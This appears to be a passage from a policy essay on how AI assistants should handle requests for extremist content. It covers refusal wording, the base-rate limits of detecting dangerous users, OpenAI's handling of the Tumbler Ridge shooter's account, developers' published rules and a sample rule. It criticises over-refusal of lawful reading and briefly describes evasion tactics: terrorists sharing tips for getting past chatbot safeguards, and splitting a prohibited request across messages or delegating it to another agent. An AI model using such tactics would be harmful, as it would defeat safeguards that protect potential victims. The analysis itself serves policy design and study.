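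It would be better for the assistant to ask whether the subscriber wants to hear the other side. The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part in a study, whereas the subscriber has agreed only to receive a digest. The people who say yes will probably be those most open to changing their minds, so asking reduces the effect. Consent is worth that reduction when the subscribers are adults reading lawful material.

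The user should also be able to switch the arguments off, although the people who most need to hear them may be the first to do so. Even with the arguments off, the assistant shouldn't agree with the movement. It can attribute a false claim to the channel that made it, but it shouldn't repeat the claim as fact.

With these safeguards, the objection is weak against a brief correction with a source, but it is still a good one against political persuasion the user didn't ask for.

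### How people react to refusals

If the assistant does refuse, its wording affects how the user reacts, according to earlier research summarised in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues, people found brief denials more frustrating, and less useful and appropriate, than replies that explained the refusal or redirected them. In a 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues, people reacted more negatively to unexplained refusals than to replies that gave safe general information and withheld the dangerous details. A summary of a manifesto that leaves out its weapons chapter would be an example of such a partial reply.

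These studies measured what people thought of the replies, not whether a politely refused user stops looking or becomes less extreme.

The reason an assistant gives for refusing can also cause trouble. Li and colleagues distinguish refusals that give no reason from those that cite the model's inability, company policy or the wrongness of the request. They put 200 harmful requests to 16 models, and most of the models mainly replied that the request was wrong. The researchers worry that such replies may shame or provoke people on sensitive subjects.

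The experiment on antisemitic beliefs gives another reason to avoid moralising. Telling people that their belief was dangerous was far less effective than giving them evidence against it. The comparison is loose because nobody in that experiment was asking for a document, but a refusal that condemns the user and offers no argument seems likely to cause resentment without persuading them. If the assistant is refusing because of a company rule, it should say so.

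### The subscriber's digest in three versions

In a hypothetical case, the subscriber asks for the morning digest after the movement's main channel has announced a march, posted a speech and claimed that migrants committed 80 per cent of the city's violent crime last year. The police figure is 20 per cent.

In the first version, the assistant replies, "I can't help with that." The subscriber doesn't know whether the movement, the crime claim or a technical fault prompted this reply. They open the app instead and read the 80 per cent figure without any context.

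In the second version, the assistant gives the time of the march, summarises the speech and adds context. It writes, "The channel says migrants committed 80 per cent of violent crime here last year. According to police figures, it was 20 per cent." It links to both sources and doesn't comment on the movement.

In the third version, the assistant disagrees openly. It sends the complete digest, then adds, "I think the post about crime is wrong. Would you like to hear why?" If the subscriber says yes, the assistant asks what they find convincing about the claim and responds to that with evidence. If they say no, it drops the subject and doesn't ask again the next morning.

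The second version is the best default, as long as the assistant corrects equally clear errors in any party's posts and the subscriber can turn the corrections off. One line about crime figures probably won't change the subscriber's politics, but it doesn't need to, because repeating a wrong number without comment makes a digest worse, whichever movement it covers. The third version is reasonable as an occasional offer, but if the assistant did it daily, it would be doing political canvassing that the subscriber didn't ask for.

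The aggrieved user's case is different because this user has praised killers to the assistant, and silence could seem like agreement. The assistant should disagree without waiting for permission. It can say in a sentence or two that the murders were wrong, correct any false claim the user has repeated, and then ask about the original grievance. It should probably stop there unless the user wants to continue. The practitioners Blasiak consulted warned that people may feel that an overly assertive chatbot is manipulating or monitoring them, and that one badly judged message could permanently deter someone from seeking help.

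## Telling who is at risk, and when to alert others

All the advice on treating the aggrieved user assumes that the assistant can tell this user apart from a student with the same reading list (the detection premise). A mistake does very little harm if the assistant only adds a sentence of disagreement. It does much more harm if the assistant refuses a journalist's work request, or if the company sends police to the home of someone who was writing a novel.

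### What the assistant has to go on

The assistant can draw on the user's wording, the purpose they give, their past conversations, and changes in how they talk.

Wording seems the most promising, because extremist forums develop slang that outsiders can't follow. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models understand this slang. They collected 19.4 million posts from the Incels forum and Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. Sociologists who specialise in these groups marked which of 3,050 words from each forum were insider language, and seven models attempted the same task.

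The best model scored 80 per cent on the Incels words and 64 per cent on the Stormfront words, on a measure that penalises both missed slang and false alarms. Some mistakes were serious. In one post, the model Llama 3.3 translated slang for suicide and for mass murder as forming romantic relationships and feeling extreme distress or rage.

Example posts helped the models define slang. Llama 3.3 defined 90 per cent of Incels terms correctly when it saw ten posts containing each term, compared with 45 per cent when it saw none. But when the models had to decide whether a word was slang, example posts led most of them to catch more slang and also to mislabel more ordinary words. De Kock and colleagues suspect that naming the forum the posts came from influenced the models. An assistant that remembers a user's interest in such a forum could likewise mistake that user's ordinary words for slang.

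These models date from 2024, and current ones probably do better. But even perfect understanding of the slang wouldn't show who is dangerous, because Incels members also use it to recommend exercise. Moderators and researchers type the same words in their work, and a mother who finds a strange phrase in her son's messages might paste it into the assistant.

Users can easily lie about their purpose. ICCT points to research showing that terrorists share tips on getting past chatbots' safeguards, and a cover story is an obvious thing to try. Honest users often can't prove their purpose. A freelance journalist may have no employer to vouch for them, and the mother may not want to tell a company about her son.

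Past conversations are more informative, but they make professionals look the most suspicious. A terrorism researcher may have asked for dozens of manifestos over several years, far more than most sympathisers would read. Religious minorities can look suspicious because of the subjects they discuss. A Muslim who often asks about jihad and martyrdom may be preparing a sermon or arguing with a cousin. A detector built from technology platforms' lists, which focus on jihadism, would probably flag this person sooner than a far-right sympathiser.

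Change over time is probably the best signal, because the comparison is with the user's own past rather than with other people. It still misleads when a reporter moves to a new beat, somebody converts to a religion, or a man whose sister died in an attack starts reading everything he can about the attacker. It's also unclear how well models detect gradual change. Windeler and Rice say few studies have examined long conversations about violent extremism, and safeguards can break down as conversations get longer.

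### How often a flag would be right

Even a good detector would mostly flag harmless people, because so few users are dangerous. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of the users who would go on to attack somebody, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The table applies this detector to 10 million users at two base rates. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

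| | If 1 user in 100,000 is dangerous | If 1 user in 1,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users | 100 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous users flagged | 90 | 9,000 |
| Harmless users flagged | 99,999 | 99,900 |
| Flags that are right | About 1 in 1,100 | About 1 in 12 |

If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of dangerous users the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless users it wrongly flags, the proportion of flags that are right is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is tiny, this proportion depends almost entirely on *f*. For half the flags to be right at the lower base rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 110,000 harmless users.

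The lower base rate may be too high. ICCT reported in October 2026 that it had identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. If 100 million people in those regions use chatbots, and each plot had one plotter, then about 1 user in 9 million was a plotter. ICCT can count only the plots that came to light, and it was looking for AI in the planning, so it would leave out an attacker who had only read propaganda with an assistant's help. Even if the true number were a hundred times higher, the rate would be about 1 user in 90,000.

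A detector is also hard to test with so few known cases. If it caught ten of the eleven plotters, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to over 99 per cent.

Defenders of detection can reply that the assistant only needs to screen people who ask for extremist material. This does help. If 1 per cent of users make such requests and every dangerous user is among them, the base rate in the screened group is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, and 1 flag in 12 is correct.

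That is close to the best case, and two things are likely to make it worse. Some dangerous users will never ask for such material. If only half of dangerous users ask, about 1 flag in 23 is right, and the detector misses 55 per cent of all dangerous users. The harmless people who ask are also harder to tell apart from dangerous users than ordinary users are, because they include researchers, moderators and worried parents. If the detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent, only about 1 flag in 112 is right, even if every dangerous user asks.

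Human reviewers can improve on this. If they read all the flagged conversations at the lower base rate, dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the real cases, about 1 in 13 of the remaining cases would involve a dangerous person. But company staff would have to read the private conversations of about 100,000 people, of whom 90 are dangerous.

Being right once in 12 or 13 times could justify adding a line of context or asking whether the user is all right, since these do almost no harm to the other 11 or 12 people. That accuracy is a poor basis for refusing lawful material, and a worse one for calling the police.

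### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI made the best-known decision about whether to report a user. Its automated system had flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, for what CGTN (2026) describes as conversations about violent scenarios. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police.

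OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but didn't alert the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that, from what it could see at the time, OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

Some employees apparently disagreed. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported that staff had debated a referral. According to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, people suing the company claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The British Columbia government alleges that the company's leaders rejected that advice. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, notes that no court had tested the province's allegations.

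The user opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning offenders missed. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Police said about 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public.

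The attack may not have been extremist. DW reported soon afterwards that police didn't know the motive, and OpenAI had flagged talk of violence rather than requests for propaganda. The case is therefore better evidence about how to handle signs of violence than about who should be allowed to read a manifesto.

It is also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that one telephone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented it. But the RCMP already knew about the shooter. Officers had visited several times over her mental health and had sometimes taken her into custody for assessment, according to Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history* (2026). Police had also seized guns from the family home a couple of years earlier, then returned them after a successful court petition.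 Global News (2026) reports that police had never seized the two guns they believe she used.

A referral might therefore have led to just one more visit. But only the police could have connected the conversations with the mental health calls and the guns. OpenAI had only the conversations, and a report that looks inconclusive to a company may matter a great deal to someone who has the other records.

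### Changes at OpenAI, lawsuits and a bill

In the same letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had broadened its referral criteria to cover users who pose a risk of imminent violence but don't mention a target, a method or a time. Under these criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police.

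OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It has hundreds of millions of users, so that is roughly one user in a million, or fewer. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. We also can't tell from the figure how many of those people were dangerous.

On 30 October OpenAI announced further limits, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). When recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that someone could misuse. It will also give less detail about past mass attacks and the attackers, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and even if the information is available elsewhere online. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in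 2027 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026).

The limit on discussing past attacks treats everyone as a possible risk, so the assistant doesn't have to work out who is one. This is easy to defend when the limit withholds details of an attacker's weapons, which the student doesn't need, but harder if it also gives the student a vaguer account of what the attacker believed.

OpenAI and Altman face 41 lawsuits in California over the shooting, from survivors, victims' families, the provincial government and the local school district. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a psychotherapist's for some users, including the shooter. In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all the lawsuits. According to McIntyre, it argued that neither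 the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it does books and video games.

On 3 December 2026 a federal judge ordered that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations be released on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the American statute that protects electronic communications. The judge found the privacy law argument too vague and ruled that OpenAI hadn't shown the statute applied to ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order to give documents to British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who is investigating the case (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler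 Ridge shooting*, 2026).

Canada's federal government has proposed a law, Bill C-34, that covers chatbots as well as social media. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct them to a crisis service where a person is available right then. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* describes this as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge.

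Canada's Bill C-34 wouldn't directly require companies to report users to the police. Instead, a new regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Companies would also have to disclose any criteria they use for such reports. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that companies will treat this as encouragement to report, and that police could then get private conversations without the judge's permission they would otherwise need. By contrast, British Columbia's attorney general said the bill fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The bill had reached second reading in the House of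 Commons by August.

### What people stop reading and saying

Monitoring also affects people whom nobody ever flags, because they change what they read when they think someone is watching. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when press reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency was monitoring the internet. Views fell immediately, and the trend changed from rising to falling.

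The study counted page views, so it can't show who stopped reading or why. News events also affect how many people look up terrorism, and may explain some of the change. But the timing is consistent with readers fearing surveillance, and anyone could lawfully read these encyclopaedia articles.

An assistant could have a larger effect than that, because its user may have left more than a record of page views. They may also have explained why they were reading, what they thought of it and how they had been sleeping. The California ruling also shows that a court can make such conversations public. No study seems to have examined yet whether people have become more guarded with assistants since Tumbler Ridge.

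The people who become guarded may include those who most need to talk. Someone frightened by their own anger might tell an assistant about it before telling anyone they know. If they expect a visit from the police, they will say nothing, and the assistant won't be able to disagree with them or put them in touch with someone who can help. Members of religious minorities and others who already distrust the police will probably be the first to stop confiding in it.

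A person thinking about an attack may give up on the idea when they realise that somebody could read their messages, and that deterrence would be welcome. But they can also hide their intentions or switch to an open-weight model on their own computer, which no company monitors. If only dangerous users learn to hide, the detector catches fewer of them while flagging just as many harmless users.

### A threshold for alerting others

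The monitoring worked the first time in the Tumbler Ridge case, though the case is sometimes taken as a reason to monitor users more closely. The automated system found the account among hundreds of millions, and people read the conversations. If the plaintiffs are right, the mistake came afterwards, when the company required more evidence of imminent planning than its own reviewers thought necessary. So the case supports a lower threshold for alerting others once a trained person has read the conversation and believes the user may seriously hurt someone. The company shouldn't then wait for a named target or a date.

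The comparison with psychotherapists only partly supports this. California law now ties a therapist's duty to a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, a stricter test than OpenAI's new criteria. A therapist can also ask the patient follow-up questions, while a reviewer has only the text. The reviewer may therefore never learn who the victim is, but is also more likely to mistake a short story for a plan.

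The lower threshold is a harder choice than it seems in hindsight. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone. The company's incentives have also changed, because one missed report has led to 41 lawsuits. A needless report has almost no consequences for the company, and the person reported may never find out why the police came. OpenAI and its competitors are therefore likely to report too many people unless someone checks their reports.

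Reading habits and opinions alone shouldn't be grounds for a report. At the base rates above, nearly everyone reported for requesting manifestos would be harmless. Some governments would also welcome the names. In Russia, a company that passed on such searches would be helping to punish people just for reading.

Telling a relative isn't always safer than telling the police. The relative may be abusive or a potential victim. In Tumbler Ridge, the shooter's mother and brother were the first to die. A company can't usually tell from a conversation what a family is like, so it shouldn't contact relatives by default.

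Closing the account is also a poor substitute for a referral. It stops the company from helping a possible attacker, but it removes one of the few places where anyone might notice that person getting worse. The shooter also soon returned with a second account. When reviewers are worried but don't think the threat is credible enough for the police, it may be better to keep the account open, withhold anything that could help with violence, and keep offering help from a person.

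By this standard, the user's grievances and admiration for attackers justify disagreement and an offer of help, but not a call to the police. If the user starts talking about hurting people, a trained reviewer should read the conversation and contact the police if the threat seems credible.

An assistant can refuse to help with the propagandist's leaflet or withhold the weapons chapter without judging the person asking. But it can't reliably tell an archivist from a fan when both ask for the same manifesto, so if it refused based on a guess about who was asking, it would mostly turn away people who had done nothing to deserve it.

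## How a refusal or nudging rule can be written

An assistant can't reliably tell an archivist from a fan, so a workable rule has to depend mainly on what the user has said and what the answer would contain. The big developers' published rules partly do this. They cover propagandists fairly clearly but are much vaguer about people who want to read extremist content.

### OpenAI's rule on extremism

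The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's behaviour specification, prohibits the model from creating content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence" (OpenAI, 2025). The model may still discuss such agendas factually or critically, for instance in news reporting, history or education. Neither users nor companies that build products on the model can override the rule.

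OpenAI explains the rule with examples. A user who asks about ISIS should get a factual account of the group, including its mass killings. A user who asks for a pamphlet to convince young people to join ISIS should get a refusal, along with an outline of how such pamphlets work and how families can counter them. Adding a disclaimer doesn't make the pamphlet acceptable. Both requests are about ISIS, but somebody could print the pamphlet and recruit with it.

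The rule also covers quotation. If a user wants an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", the model may quote a line, but it must label the line as propaganda and explain the harm rather than present it as a historical curiosity.

In another example, the right answer depends on who is asking rather than on the text. A user says they have been considering joining ISIS because it defends traditions. The model should explain what the group has done, warn that supporting it may be a crime, and suggest talking to someone they trust, without lecturing. OpenAI considers a detached account of how people are recruited and travel to conflict zones the wrong answer here, although the model could presumably give one to the student.

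A separate rule affects the three users who want existing material. The model may translate, summarise or reformat sensitive text that the user supplies, even if it couldn't have written that text itself. OpenAI reasons that a summary adds little to the harm a person could do with a document they already have. But the model may not use a title or link from the user to retrieve disallowed content. So a subscriber who pasted in forty posts could get a summary, while one who sent the assistant to the channel might not, if some of the posts counted as disallowed. This is an odd result, because the channel is public and the subscriber can open it at any time.

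OpenAI has since revised the Spec, publishing a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new text starts from faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The wording on extremism may have changed, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the most serious prohibitions unchanged.

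Under one new passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, the model can point out consequences that a user might regret, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. So an assistant that expected the subscriber to grow out of the movement couldn't use that expectation as a reason to drop the digest.

### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits people from using the company's products to incite, facilitate or promote violent extremism, or to give material support to organisations or individuals associated with it. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the policy, dates the current version to 12 November 2026.

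The policy doesn't mention reading or collecting extremist content, but a few of its other clauses might apply. One bans promoting or glorifying graphic violence, which might cover a fan's collection of attack footage but probably not an archivist's. Another bans monitoring a person's online activities without their consent. Read literally, that could cover a daily digest of one leader's posts, though Anthropic clearly meant surveillance and exempts journalism. Anthropic also runs separate real-time safeguards that can block a request even when the user has complied with the whole policy, and it acknowledges that a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation.

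Anthropic relies more on a document it calls a constitution to shape the behaviour of its model, Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that works best for the whole group. Those sending the student's request would mostly be students, journalists and curious people, whereas the group requesting the leaflet would include far more people who meant to use it.

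Google's generative AI policy, revised in December 2024, prohibits generating or distributing content that facilitates violent extremism or terrorism, but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Meta's policy for its Llama models bans promoting or furthering terrorism, and xAI's 2025 policy bans promoting serious harm to human life. None of these policies was written for users who want to read extremist content.

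| Published rules | What they leave open for the subscriber | What they leave open for the collector |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec | Whether a neutral daily digest "aids" a movement that is edging towards violence | Whether saving a file without displaying it counts as retrieving disallowed content |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Whether following a hateful but lawful movement is ever a violation | Whether owning a manifesto or footage matters if the user doesn't promote it |
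| Google's 2024 policy | Whether relaying a post counts as distributing it | Whether a private archive qualifies for the documentary exception |

### Topic, purpose or output

A rule can depend on the topic of a request, the user's purpose or the content of the answer. Topic is the easiest to check but the worst basis for refusing, because a rule against discussing manifestos would block both the student who studies them and the fan who admires them. A topic ban would also be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which commits the company to letting people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions, while keeping guardrails against real harm.

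The user's purpose is the most morally relevant factor, but an assistant usually has only the user's word for it. OpenAI's 2025 rule on illicit behaviour makes the answer depend on stated purpose even when the information is easy to find. The model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre for someone who asks, but refuse if the person says they want to build the bomb, even though the formula is in school textbooks. OpenAI argues that helping after such a statement would implicitly endorse the plan, which is close to the argument from complicity. When the purpose is unclear, the model should usually assume the best and help. It should never question users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse, so users face no equivalent of the reply card in *Lamont*.

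OpenAI moved away from judging purpose in 2025. Its earlier safety training had taught models to decide whether a request seemed harmful and then either answer fully or refuse. With GPT-5, released that August, it introduced "safe completion", in which training rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits. The reply to the pamphlet request has this form because it explains propaganda without producing any. OpenAI's October 2026 limits on details of past mass attacks also apply regardless of why the user asks.

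The main advantage of limiting the output is that the assistant doesn't have to know who is asking. A propagandist who claims to be a novelist still gets no usable leaflet, and an honest student doesn't need to prove anything.

An output rule also has drawbacks. Everyone gets the less detailed answer, including the historian who needed the part left out. The line between explaining extremist material and supplying it is also less clear than the ISIS examples suggest. OpenAI's example reply describes how recruitment pamphlets build an "us versus them" story, promise belonging and push for quick action, and a propagandist could use that as an outline. The outline is very general, and parents and teachers need the same information, so the tradeoff seems right. But a dangerous user still gets some help under an output rule, though less than without one.

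### Other design choices

#### Rules or judgement

In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI argues that a more intelligent model would still need written rules. Intelligence doesn't settle which values should take priority when they conflict. If a model were told only to be helpful and safe, the public would have no specific rule about refusals to dispute. Written rules also help when a model has little context, as is usually the case when a stranger asks for a manifesto.

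Rules go out of date, though, because a movement can invent a coded call for violence the week after a developer publishes them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. For extremist content, the developer could write firm rules for what the assistant must never produce and let it judge whether a coded phrase falls under them. This would give the assistant much less discretion than letting it judge which movements deserve an audience.

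#### Yes-or-no or graded answers

A yes-or-no rule is predictable, and users can see when the assistant has applied it. Under a graded rule, the assistant can give the student a summary without the weapons chapter, which is what most people would want. But a user may not notice that something is missing, so a graded rule must also require the assistant to disclose omissions. OpenAI's 2025 Spec had a more general requirement that the model shouldn't quietly apply higher-level instructions in a way that misleads the user, with exceptions for explicitly confidential instructions. A rule on political reading shouldn't have such exceptions.

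#### Single messages or whole conversations

A propagandist might ask for a list of young men's grievances, then a slogan, then a page layout. Each request is innocent on its own, and the assistant can tell that the user is making a leaflet only by considering the whole conversation. The same is true of a collector who asks for a bomb manual one paragraph at a time.

Looking at the whole conversation also exposes the terrorism researcher to suspicion. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new Spec has a section on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. A developer could let the assistant consider whether requests across several messages add up to a prohibited output, but forbid it to draw conclusions from the pattern of a person's interests. The assistant would then treat five requests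 that together make a leaflet as a request for a leaflet, but would not hold fifty requests for different manifestos against the user. The assistant also shouldn't pass the pieces to another agent. Mowshowitz notes that under the new Spec, the model should not get around restrictions by delegating.

#### Fixed rules or settings

OpenAI sorts its instructions by who can change them. Nobody outside the company can change the firmest ones, users can change some defaults by asking explicitly, and context can override the weakest defaults. The ban on recruitment material belongs in the first group. Corrections in a digest belong in the second, where the subscriber can turn them off but the assistant can't assume that a sympathiser wants them off.

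Newsroom America describes the 2026 Spec as treating objectivity the same way. Users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't adopt one because it guesses they want to hear it. A subscriber could therefore ask for the digest in the movement's own voice. If the movement is lawful and peaceful, this seems no worse than asking for a speech for any other cause, although the result would be close to campaign material.

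### Comparing the harm with the cost

A developer can check its choices with some simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that the material would move the requester to serious harm, *r* the share of that risk a refusal removes, *H* the harm, and *C* the cost of refusing a legitimate user. Helping has an expected cost of *pH*. Refusing leaves *p*(1 − *r*)*H* of that harm and adds (1 − *p*)*C* in costs to legitimate users. Refusing is therefore better only if

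*p* × *r* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

The table applies this to an ordinary requester and to someone with an alarming history. It then does the same for a nudge, such as a line of context, assuming that a nudge is a fifth as effective as a refusal and burdens the user a hundredth as much. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Response and requester | Chance of serious harm (*p*) | Share of risk removed | Harm needed to justify it |
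|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, ordinary requester | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | About 200,000 × *C* |
| Refusal, alarming history | 0.05 | 0.3 | About 63 × *C* |
| Nudge, ordinary requester | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | About 10,000 × *C* |
| Nudge, alarming history | 0.05 | 0.06 | About 3 × *C* |

Even at a ratio of 200,000, the assistant should refuse if *C* is the twenty minutes the student loses to a refusal. One death that takes away forty years of life takes away about a million such periods, which is five times the threshold.

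The inputs are probably wrong, however. Suppose again that 100 million people use chatbots and 1 per cent of them ask for extremist material. If *p* were 1 in 10,000, the material would lead 100 of those one million people to serious violence. ICCT's count of eleven known plots is only a rough guide, but it suggests a lower number. If the material led ten people to serious violence, refusing would be worthwhile only if each of them would otherwise kill about two people. If it led one person to serious violence, the threshold would be about 19 deaths.

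The other inputs are no more certain. For someone who relies on the assistant to read aloud or translate, *C* is far more than twenty minutes. The effect of refusing, *r*, could even be negative if refusals send dangerous users to an assistant that praises the manifesto, and in that case no amount of harm would justify refusing. A developer can therefore get either answer for the student by choosing different plausible numbers, so it shouldn't present such a calculation as proof.

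The second row is less sensitive. Sixty-three times twenty minutes is 21 hours, and any serious attack does more harm than the loss of 21 hours. Even if refusing removed only 1 per cent of the risk, the threshold would be about 26 days. If an assistant knew that a user had a 5 per cent chance of being moved to violence, it should refuse even though refusals rarely work. But the assistant can't infer a chance anywhere near 5 per cent from the aggrieved user's history.

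Nudges with small drawbacks do well throughout, because replacing a refusal with a nudge reduces the drawbacks much more than the benefit. They also make refusal harder to justify. On the table's assumptions, the harm would have to be about a quarter greater to justify refusing instead of nudging than to justify refusing instead of simply helping. If the nudge were four-fifths as effective as a refusal, the harm would have to be five times as great.

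### The objection that rights do not trade this way

Many people will think this arithmetic is the wrong way to decide what somebody may read. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, meaning that a government can't override them just because doing so would slightly increase overall welfare. The student has done nothing wrong, but under this calculation the assistant refuses them because of what a few strangers might do with the same text.

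The objection is strongest against a government. A user has no general right to a company's help, so a developer that declines to fetch one document isn't overriding a right in Dworkin's sense. But the objection does rule out counting "the user might come to support the movement" as part of *H* in the formula, because that would treat an adult's own political judgement as a harm.

Not adding up gains and losses across people can also favour refusal. In an example of Scanlon's, a worker, Jones, is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue Jones however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering. Likewise, one might say that no number of minutes lost by students could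 outweigh a murder.

The cases differ because Jones is certainly suffering, while a summary adds a tiny and very uncertain risk to any one person's life. We routinely accept risks of that size, such as when we let delivery vans drive past schools. Still, anyone who rejects the arithmetic for the student's sake has to explain why imposing the risk on the victim is acceptable. A reasonable compromise is to use rights to decide what counts as a harm, and the arithmetic only to compare requests roughly.

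### A sample rule

The following draft applies these choices to an adult's personal assistant.

1. This rule covers material that promotes or justifies violence, or the denial of rights, for an ideological cause.
2. The assistant never writes or improves material that incites violence or recruits for a violent group. It never supplies instructions for weapons or attacks, even as part of a longer document. It doesn't produce either one in pieces or through another agent.
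3. The assistant explains, summarises and briefly quotes any other material that the user may lawfully read. It doesn't ask why they want it.
4. If the user asks for a full text, the assistant fetches it where the law allows, removes any instructions covered by clause 2, and adds a short note about the author. It doesn't fetch footage that attackers made of their killings.
5. In a regular digest, the assistant follows only the channels the user has chosen. It attributes claims, corrects clear factual errors with a source, and treats all movements alike. If a post calls for violence, the digest reports that fact without repeating the call.
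6. The assistant doesn't suggest further extremist content that the user hasn't requested.
7. If the user praises attacks on people, the assistant says that it disagrees and offers help from a person. It summarises attackers' writings for this user instead of supplying them in full. A user's religion, reading history or interest in a subject never triggers this clause.
8. If the user talks about hurting someone, the assistant withholds anything that could help them do it and directs them to a crisis service that is open. A trained person reviews the conversation.
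9. The assistant says what it has left out and whether the reason is the law or a company rule. It never pretends that it couldn't find something.
10. Users can turn off the notes in clause 4 and the corrections in clause 5. For users under 18, the assistant supplies summaries with context in place of full texts.

| Request | Result under the sample rule | A change that some people would make |
|---|---|---|
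| The student's summary | An account of the attacker's beliefs and actions, with short quotations and no weapons details | Use only historians' accounts, so that the attacker's words get no further circulation |
| The subscriber's digest | A complete digest with sources and corrections, apart from any calls for violence | Leave corrections off until the subscriber asks for them |
| The collector's file | The manifesto without instructions, and no footage | Refuse full texts, or give verified archivists everything |
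| The propagandist's leaflet | No leaflet for a violent group, but an explanation of how such leaflets work | Extend the ban to lawful movements that demean a minority |
| The aggrieved user's reading | A summary, open disagreement and an offer of human help | Supply the full text as well, or refuse to summarise it |

Whether the propagandist gets help depends on the group. Clause 2 allows the assistant to write a leaflet for a peaceful movement with unpleasant aims, as it would for any party. OpenAI's 2025 Spec is stricter, because a separate rule bans hateful content about protected groups whether or not it promotes violence. People who care most about the leaflet's targets will prefer OpenAI's version. Clause 2 can be defended on the grounds that definitions of hatred vary more than definitions of incitement, but it is hard to defend writing a leaflet that compares a minority to vermin.

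Clause 4 will annoy archivists, who need complete and unaltered files. A developer could let archives, newsrooms and universities apply for verified access, as Anthropic already lets some cybersecurity and life sciences users apply for adjusted safeguards. This would help institutions much more than the freelance journalist or the worried mother, and it would leave the developer with a list of people who read extremist material. Verification should therefore be required only for the footage and unedited files that clause 4 withholds, not for reading a manifesto.

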